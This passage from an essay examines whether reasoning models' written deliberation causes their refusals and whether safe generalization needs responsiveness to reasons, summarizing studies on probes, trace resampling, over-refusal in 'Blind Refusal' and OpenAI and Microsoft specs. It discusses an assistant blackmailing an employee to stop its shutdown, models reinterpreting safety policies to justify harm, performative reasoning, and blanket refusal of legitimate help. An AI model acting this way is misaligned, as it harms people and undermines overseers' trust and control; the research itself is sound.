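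Writing out their thinking didn't make any of the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each request with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decision in each set. Where the two decisions differed, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request with thinking, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. So thinking changed some decisions, but mostly by making a model more or less willing to comply with any request, harmful or not.

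### Models with extra safety training

The researchers also gave all four models extra training with six published safety methods. Most of these trained the model on safety reasoning, and two also used rewards or preferences. None of the resulting models both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than the original. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87 to 31 percent but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6 to 45 percent. Another made GPT-OSS-20B much more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests.

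The extra training also did not reliably make the written deliberation matter more. Two of the methods trained a model on its own reasoning. Afterwards, the probe could predict refusals about as well as before, and the traces contained fewer switches, including fewer that affected the reply. Two other methods used reasoning from outside sources. They lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average and reduced the total number of switches, but the number that affected the reply stayed about the same.

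AUROC may have dropped because the models were making some decisions during the reasoning instead of when they read the prompt, or because training on unfamiliar text made their decisions noisier. The number of switches that mattered did not rise, so there is little sign that the models learned to deliberate.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that six small models that had learned safety reasoning from larger ones often wrote recognizable safety reasoning but then gave a harmful reply. Many requests that had drawn a harmful reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight replies to each request.

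Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each trained student's internal activity with that of the same model before training. The two were more alike on harmful replies than on safe ones. Picking the least similar of the eight replies lowered the rate of harmful replies by 28 to 35 percent on average across three benchmarks, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. They conclude that the harmful replies come from habits the original model kept. But the similarity is only a correlation. Training taught the students to reply safely, so the trained and original models would probably differ most on safe replies whatever caused the harmful ones.

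### Rerunning the same request

If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, something besides the prompt affects the outcome. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) used this variation to test whether the reasoning matters. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline. Each model wrote five separate reasoning traces for each request, and the researchers sampled five final replies from each trace. An automatic evaluator that couldn't see the reasoning scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

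They then compared two standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary:

variation given the request = standard deviation of all 25 scores

variation given the trace = average standard deviation of the 5 scores from each trace

Suppose a model writes two traces for a request, and it always refuses after the first and always complies after the second. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 overall but 0 within each trace, which shows that the outcome depends on which trace the model writes.

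Fixing the reasoning trace greatly reduced the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average variation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was nearly certain once the reasoning was complete. On some requests, the variation fell from about 0.5 to almost nothing, which chance can't explain. A small drop would mean little, because five scores tend to vary less than 25 do, but if every reply were an independent coin toss, the average would fall only from about 0.49 to 0.43.

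This is good causal evidence. The request and the weights are the same every time, so if the replies after one trace consistently differ from the replies after another, the text of the traces must be responsible. But the evidence doesn't show which part of the text matters. If a trace ends by stating that the model must refuse, the reply could depend on that statement alone and not on the reasons before it.

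### The first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was settled. For each of two models, they chose 32 requests on which different traces led to different outcomes but replies to the same trace almost always had the same outcome. Typically, two or three of a request's five traces led to compliance and the others to refusal. They had the model restart from the prompt alone, then with the first sentence of a trace added, then with the first two, and so on. From each starting point, the model finished the reasoning and replied ten times.

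In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the variation dropped sharply in the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it decreased more gradually over the reasoning.

The researchers then took opening sentences from the distilled model's traces and had the model continue from each one 15 times. Even when two openings meant nearly the same thing, one could lead almost always to refusal and the other almost always to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, R1. Both models may have learned from R1's transcripts to associate some openings with refusal and others with compliance, although the researchers didn't test R1 itself.

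In these cases the written text decides whether the model refuses, but not because the model has weighed reasons. Two sentences with the same meaning give the same reasons for refusing, so if swapping one for the other reverses the decision, the decision depends on the wording. The text that follows may discuss the law and the possible victims at length, but the outcome is usually settled by then.

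Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the cause, since a student model that imitates its teacher's reasoning can learn to write what looks like deliberation without using it to decide. This fits the evidence on distilled models' mathematics, but comparing the distilled model with GPT-OSS-20B can't establish it, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training, whereas DeepSeek documents none for its distilled models. The chosen requests are also unusual for GPT-OSS-20B, which refused most requests every time.

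### How both findings can be true

One study concludes that thinking is mostly post hoc and the other that it causally influences refusals, but their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions.

Both groups found that replies agree once a trace, or even just its start, is fixed. The Princeton researchers took this as a sign that the rest of the thinking adds little. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared this agreement with the variation between traces, which continuation variance does not measure. If four of a model's eight traces always led to refusal and the other four always led to compliance, continuation variance would be zero, even though the trace entirely determined the outcome.

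The two sets of results also cover different kinds of requests. The Princeton results pool thousands of requests, including many where the model always makes the same decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results cover only requests where the outcome varied between traces. A probe could predict nearly all the decisions in the pooled set and still do poorly on the requests where rewriting the reasoning changes the outcome.

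Even when a probe correctly predicts a decision before the model writes its reasoning, the decision may depend on that reasoning. A request might reliably lead the model to write that the request involves fraud, and that sentence might reliably lead it to refuse. The refusal would then be predictable from the start, but the model might not refuse if someone removed the sentence. To find out, researchers have to change the written reasoning and check whether the decision changes.

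*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of ordinary yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. On the anachronism task, probes that read the models' activity before they wrote any reasoning predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.988 to 1.000. The probes did worse on logic problems (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

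When the researchers then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning that supported the wrong answer, more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions changed in every model. The reasoning therefore usually wasn't necessary for the original answer, which was predictable in advance, but misleading reasoning was often sufficient to change it.

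Cox and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity along the direction the probe had found, which often reversed the answer. In one case, the model had correctly said it was implausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. After the change, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the statement plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. An answer that is predictable before the model writes its reasoning can therefore shape that reasoning, determine the final answer regardless of it, or both. The researchers applied the change at every token, including the answer itself, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from an early commitment to an answer.

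### Easy and hard questions

Earlier tests found that models tend to depend more on written reasoning when a task is hard for them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of GPT-OSS-20B. They compared easy multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, with hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

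They tried to identify the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning in three ways. A probe read the model's internal activity, a prompt made the model answer on the spot, and a second language model, the monitor, looked for a conclusion in the text so far. If the probe knows the answer long before the monitor does, the model is writing as though it were undecided when its answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measured it by how differently the two accuracies rose as the reasoning went on:

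performativity = average |increase in probe accuracy per step − increase in monitor accuracy per step|

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A score near zero means the probe and the monitor improved together. On the easy questions, the probe was accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only as the text revealed the answer. On the hard ones, both started near chance and improved gradually. GPT-OSS-120B's score on hard questions is still well above R1's, so difficulty doesn't remove the probe's early lead in every model.

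In one easy example, the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question, and it went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was correct for an older version. Its prediction changed at about the same time as R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3.

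Such changes of mind were about half as common, per step, in responses where the probe had been at least 90 percent confident throughout, so they carry some information about whether the model is uncertain. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither the written change of mind nor the change in the probe's prediction consistently came first, so these results don't show that the writing caused the change.

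Refusals could follow the same pattern, with the model deciding obvious requests at once and borderline ones during its reasoning. The Princeton researchers deliberately used difficult requests, though, including harmful ones that models often answer and harmless ones that sound dangerous. But such requests don't necessarily make a model uncertain. Qwen3-8B complied with 87 percent of the harmful requests, and it may have been confidently wrong about many of them.

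Researchers could test this by combining the two refusal studies. They could use a probe to sort requests by how predictable the outcome is, then have the model write several traces for each and see where the outcome changes. For the unpredictable requests, they could reword each trace's first sentence without changing its meaning, and separately change a fact that bears on the decision. Suppose the blackmail assistant's reasoning begins by noting that the message would threaten Kyle. If a paraphrase of that sentence made the assistant send the message, its refusal would depend on the wording. If paraphrases made no difference, but the assistant sent the message once it contained no threat, that would be much better evidence that it refused for the reason it gave.

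## Whether safe generalization requires responsiveness to reasons

An agent is reason-responsive if its choices change when the relevant reasons change and stay the same when only irrelevant features change. Some philosophers and AI developers think a model needs something like this to behave safely in situations unlike those in its training data.

### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gave an influential account of acting for a reason. In this account, a reason combines something the agent wants with a belief that the action will help to bring it about. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Suppose a manager wants to save money and fires an employee she also dislikes. The wish to save money would justify the firing, but it is her reason only if it caused the firing. Similarly, an explanation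 of a model's choice is faithful only if the reason it gives caused the choice.

Davidson later pointed out in *Freedom to Act* (1973) that causation isn't enough for someone to act for a reason. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realizes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose, let alone for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify exactly what the right kind of chain is.

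Language models could have deviant chains too. Suppose training has made the assistant refuse whenever the word "coerce" appears in its reasoning. It writes that the threat would coerce Kyle, and refuses. If a researcher deleted that sentence, the assistant would send the threat, so an intervention test would show that the refusal depends on the stated reason. But the assistant would also refuse after writing that the message would not coerce anybody, so the sentence causes the refusal through the word "coerce" and not through its meaning. Yamaguchi and colleagues may have found a real case when they gave a distilled model opening sentences that meant nearly the same thing and got opposite decisions.

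John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), consider how the mechanism, the process that actually produced an action, would have responded to different reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern. Someone who considers $1,000 too much for a basketball ticket but would see no problem with $2,000 doesn't meet this requirement. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would respond to a good reason to act differently in at least one possible situation.

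Fischer and Ravizza set this weak standard because they want to explain moral responsibility, and we hold people responsible for ignoring reasons they could have acted on. The standard is much too weak for safety. An assistant could meet it while sending almost every threat and holding back only when the victim's life was at stake. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is also concerned with responsibility, and argues that we can hold an AI system responsible only if it has sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms. But a developer who wants to predict a model's behavior needs to know how often it responds to reasons, whether or not anyone could blame it.

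Focusing on mechanisms is still useful for testing. If an assistant reasons at length during an evaluation but answers immediately after deployment, the evaluation may have measured a mechanism that does not produce its choices there.

### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons. Lazar divides it into analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can know the right thing to do and not do it, or be bad at moral argument and still reliably do the right thing.

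Models seem to be good at the analytical part of moral reasoning. Lazar's research group had models list the morally relevant facts in 1,000 written cases, then added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The lists changed little. In another project, the group had models analyze cases for which philosophers had written detailed scoring guides, and the best models met about 60 to 70 percent of the weighted criteria. Because the philosophers had written guides rather than analyses, the group then asked the models to write guides too. These scored as high as 89 percent against the philosophers' guides.

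Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is either solved or solvable, but cautions that whoever reduces a situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters. An agent reading Kyle's emails has to find the relevant facts among hundreds of messages. The tests also don't measure what a model would do. Lazar acknowledges that the group has worked mostly on analytical competence, that alignment depends more on practical competence, and that the first may not be a good route to the second.

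### The argument

The argument that safe generalization requires reason-responsiveness has three premises:

1. Rules and examples can't cover every new situation.
2. Acting well in a situation they don't cover means tracking the reasons behind them.
3. A model that only recites those reasons doesn't track them.

It follows that a model that only recites reasons will fail in some new situations.

Lazar defends the first premise by arguing that as agents become more capable and general, the number of situations they could face grows rapidly, and any instructions for them will be incomplete and open to interpretation. People can't review every decision without losing the benefit of using agents. Developers could restrict what agents can do, but Lazar thinks this would lose much of their value and become harder as agents improve.

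The first premise is more convincing as a claim about applying rules than as a claim about how many situations there are. A single rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. "Never threaten anyone" applies to every employee the assistant will ever meet, but the assistant still has to decide what counts as a threat. Suppose company policy requires it to report undisclosed conflicts of interest, and it tells Kyle that it will report his unless he does so first. That message has the same form as blackmail. The wording of the rule doesn't settle whether it is a threat in the relevant sense, though the purpose of the rule might.

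The second premise is ambiguous because a model could track a reason in two ways. It could represent the reason and use it to decide, or its choices could simply vary as the reason varies. Acting well requires only the latter. An assistant with a strong aversion to frightening people would avoid most blackmail without any idea of coercion. It would go wrong when an action involved fear or coercion but not both, for example by failing to warn Kyle about a fire because the warning would frighten him, or by sending him a threat too polite to frighten him. A habit like this can work in a wide range of situations, but its developer would need to know where it stops matching the reason.

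Acting safely may also require less responsiveness to reasons than acting well. An assistant that stopped and asked a person whenever it was unsure could avoid serious harm without responding to many reasons, provided it was unsure in the cases where it might otherwise cause such harm.

The third premise is true only if nothing other than the model's written explanations tracks the reasons. If training has shaped an assistant's behavior directly, its choices could vary with the reasons, and generalize well, even if its written explanations have no effect on what it does.

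The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, in new situations, a model's choices have to vary with the relevant reasons closely enough to prevent serious harm. The model doesn't have to deliberate in writing or be able to explain itself, and a well-written explanation is not evidence that its choices vary this way.

### Refusing to help with bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve compliance from rules that don't, using requests for help getting around a rule. In some requests, the authority behind the rule is illegitimate, as when a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. In others, the rule itself is indefensible, somebody has applied it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. Control cases involve rules that are fair, legitimate and properly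 applied.

A Google model wrote the 1,290 cases, which covered 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. The researchers collected replies from 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply gave usable help and whether it engaged with the reasons against the rule. Sympathy alone didn't count as engagement or help, and a referral to a lawyer didn't count as help.

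The models declined 75.4 percent of requests to get around the bad rules. They helped with the other 24.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent of the control requests, so they were somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved compliance. They engaged with the reasons against the bad rules in 57.5 percent of cases, but usually declined anyway. Of the replies that declined, 56.5 percent engaged with those reasons.

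Based on these figures, models helped about 26 percent of the time when they engaged with the reasons and 23 percent of the time when they didn't, so discussing why a rule was bad was hardly associated with helping someone get around it. Pooling the models could hide a stronger link within some of them, since one model might often help without discussing the rule and another might discuss it at length and refuse. The judge credited models with engagement more often than two human reviewers did, so the true share of replies that recognized the problem is probably lower than 57.5 percent.

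Some refusals may have had a good reason unrelated to the rule. An automated check in the study flagged 57.4 percent of the bad-rule cases as requiring knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, although Lazar's essay describes the cases as involving no prospect of harm if the model helped. In the remaining cases, models still declined 59.6 percent of the time, and the gap between bad rules and control rules was 33.3 points, compared with 9.2 in the flagged cases. Models therefore responded more to the merits of a rule when danger didn't give them another reason to refuse.

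A model also has only the user's account. The checks ensured that a careful reader could tell from the request that the rule was bad, but a model can't confirm that a tenant has described a real landlord's policy accurately. Some caution could be reasonable given that uncertainty, but declining three-quarters of the time would be hard to justify when the request leaves so little doubt that the rule is bad.

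The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 models helped with 8 to 11 percent of requests to get around bad rules, and reasoning made almost no difference in the full-size version (9.7 percent with it, 9.9 percent without). Grok 4 helped with 58.0 percent of these requests, but also with 33.5 percent of the control requests. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive and not more discriminating, although the 24.5-point gap between its two rates is slightly larger than the average. Claude and Gemini models did best overall, but none of them helped often with getting around bad rules and rarely with getting around good ones.

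These refusals are unusual because the model's written reasons often favored helping, yet it declined. In most of the earlier cases, the model's explanation supported what it did, which made it hard to see that the reasons didn't determine the choice. Lazar attributes the refusals to training that teaches models to obey their own rules and, as a side effect, leads them to enforce everyone else's.

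Most of the errors such models make in the study are failures to help, so the study doesn't show that they are dangerous. But the same habit could do harm in an agent that applies rules to people. For example, an assistant that handled evictions might recognize that a rule discriminates against families and enforce it anyway.

### Bare rules, subrules and explanations

Li and colleagues compared two ways of helping a model apply its rules in new situations. One hypothesis is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The other is that detailed rules generalize better, because they cover more cases and values are too vague to constrain a model.

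The researchers wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules. The second also explained the values and motivations behind each one. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the second, so length could not explain a difference in results between those two. As in their main experiment, they trained Qwen models on documents and then conversations. They used equal amounts of material for each spec and reused the email-agent tests.

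Both additions reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules, which gives both hypotheses some support. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that training on bare rules had introduced what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. The table gives the frequency of policy misuse.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
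|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse resembles the motivated reasoning that Howe and Carroll produced with reinforcement learning. A model given a rule without an explanation can follow the rule's wording while inventing a purpose that suits what it is about to do. An explanation states the purpose, which leaves the model less room to invent one.

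That reading is plausible, but the figures measure only what the models wrote. An explained spec could have taught a model to stop citing policies in defense of harmful actions without changing how often it took them. Harmful behavior also fell, but it fell with the subrules too, so the clearest advantage of explanations is in the models' written reasoning. The explanations may also have worked as more precise rules. If a spec explains that a confidentiality rule exists to protect customers, the model learns both a reason and something about which disclosures the rule forbids. Researchers could separate these effects by testing situations in which following a rule would defeat its stated purpose. Only a model that used the purpose should then depart from the rule or ask for guidance.

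### The case against the requirement

The success of the subrules suggests that developers can make substantial progress toward safe generalization by adding detail. A stable character might also generalize safely, without detailed rules or explicit reasoning. Lazar describes a common theory that a model can initially play a vast number of characters and that later training makes one of them dominant. If that character is decent and stable, the model could behave decently in situations nobody anticipated, much as a kind person can act kindly without a theory of kindness.

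Lazar's own results give some reason to doubt that models are this stable. Lazar and two colleagues built 100 "ladders" of seven statements each, in which a feature that makes an outcome better or worse increases with each step. A ladder might start with saving one person, then five, then twenty. The models put the steps in the expected order about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then had the models compare each step with each of 30 unrelated statements and choose between the two. They ran each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the statements in half of the trials.

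If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse outcome over that alternative. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on a measure of how consistently they did this, while GLM 4.5 Base, a model without later training, scored 10 percent. Models were more reliable at recognizing which outcome was better than at choosing accordingly. Their choices also seemed less coherent on topics further from their alignment training. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character may not persist in unfamiliar situations, but hasn't yet tested this. The choices were hypothetical and often odd, and Lazar doesn't expect them to predict what models do in practice.

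A more serious objection is that an agent that responds to reasons may also respond to bad arguments. A user could tell the assistant that Kyle's shutdown order will cost lives and that only a threat can stop him in time. An assistant with a fixed rule against threats would ignore this argument, while one that weighs reasons might be persuaded. There is some evidence of this trade-off. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to depend more on the order of its reasoning, it followed misleading hints about twice as often.

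A defender can reply that a bad argument is not a good reason, so an agent that gives in to one is failing to respond to reasons. This is right as a definition, but it doesn't help a developer whose model can't always tell good arguments from bad ones. A better reply is that agents can have reasons to stick to a rule without reconsidering it. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), describes someone who has to decide on a complicated investment late at night and is too tired to trust their judgment. That person has a good reason not to act on their judgment, however attractive the investment looks.

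An assistant is in a similar position if it has limited information, can't check what users tell it, and is a constant target for manipulation. It might understand why some threats could be justified and also why it shouldn't be the one to decide. Firm rules are then compatible with responsiveness to reasons. The developer would want the assistant to respond to reasons in most situations, but for the most dangerous actions, its behavior should not change with the arguments it hears about the particular case.

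### OpenAI's spec and Microsoft's draft code

Developers disagree about how much to leave to a model's judgment. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October 2026 revision, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

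The revised spec keeps the chain of command but places it within a set of values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and the other four as harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that takes instructions only literally is of little use in cases people didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's control. Under the spec, the model should raise considerations and leave the decision to the person. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. The model must also support correction and shutdown.

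Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, gives human control an even more explicit priority. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control as AI becomes more capable than they are. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised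 version to guide its models from 2027.

Neither document leaves shutdown to the model's own assessment of the reasons. They differ more in emphasis when a task runs into a gap in the instructions. Under OpenAI's spec, the model should work out what people intend and check with them if necessary, which relies heavily on its understanding of their reasons. Microsoft's draft more readily allows the task to fail, which requires less judgment and would probably limit the damage from a model that only recites reasons.

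Even if control comes first, a model still needs judgment. A model told not to work around the rules has to recognize workarounds, including ones nobody has described. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's spec now forbids getting around a restriction by delegating the action to someone else. A model that understood the purpose of restrictions might not need this subrule. Stopping can also do harm, for example if an assistant managing a hospital's supplies halts in the middle of an order. And a model that defers to whoever is in charge could behave like the models in *Blind Refusal*, which often recognized that a rule was indefensible and upheld it anyway.

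Neither document can show how models trained on it will behave. Mowshowitz also criticizes many of the new examples in OpenAI's spec for not teaching a model what to do in hard cases, since several considerations all favor the same answer. These examples would also make poor tests, because if an action is dishonest, unkind and illegal, a refusal doesn't reveal which of these reasons the model responded to, if any.

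### Changing the fact and keeping the scene

A direct test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in one morally relevant fact and check whether the model's choice and its stated reason change together. *Blind Refusal* instead compares different stories about good and bad rules, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap.

In one version of the blackmail scene, a colleague of Kyle's asks the assistant to send him a message saying that the board will learn about his affair unless he cancels the shutdown. In the other, Kyle wrote the message himself for a training session on extortion and has asked the assistant to send it to him. The affair, the shutdown and the text of the message are the same, but the second message doesn't coerce anyone. Researchers would also need a version in which the threat is real but the surface is different, with a tax debt in place of the affair and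 a lost contract in place of the shutdown. They could then calculate two effects:

fact effect = P(refuse | real threat) − P(refuse | training exercise)

surface effect = P(refuse | affair and shutdown) − P(refuse | tax debt and lost contract)

Suppose an assistant refuses 95 percent of the time in the original scene, 10 percent in the training exercise, and 93 percent with the tax debt. The fact effect is 85 points and the surface effect is 2, as we should expect from a reason-responsive assistant. If it refused 95, 94 and 20 percent of the time instead, the effects would be 1 and 75 points, and it would be responding to the affair and the shutdown.

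The stated reasons provide a second measurement. The table shows what the possible results would suggest when the real threat becomes an exercise.

| | Stated reason changes | Stated reason stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice changes** | The assistant may be acting on the reason it gives | It responds to the fact but doesn't report it |
| **Choice stays the same** | It recognizes the difference but doesn't act on it | It has a fixed habit and a fixed explanation |

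Many of the replies in *Blind Refusal* seem to belong in the lower left cell. The upper left cell is the best result, but researchers would still have to edit the written reason to test whether it affects the choice.

That edit would raise the same problem as inserting errors into mathematical reasoning. If researchers added "Kyle wrote this message himself" to the scene with the real threat, an assistant might refuse because it had checked the emails and found the sentence false, not because it ignores its reasoning.

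They could also keep the facts the same and add a bad argument for sending the threat, to see whether the assistant responds to reasons or just to persuasion. They would need many pairs, with different wording and different moral reasons, since an assistant could learn that the phrase "training session" makes a threat acceptable. Some of those reasons should not appear in its training on explanations, because otherwise the test would show only that it had learned the reasons it was taught.

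No fixed number of pairs would prove that a model will respond to reasons everywhere. A reply in the discussion of Lazar's essay on the Cosmos Institute's website proposes a practical standard for moral character that could apply here too. Researchers would test as wide a range of behavior as possible, add tests for the ways the model might predictably fail, and accept the conclusion when nobody can think of another such test. We judge people in much the same way, but with a model, researchers can change a single fact and run the scene again.
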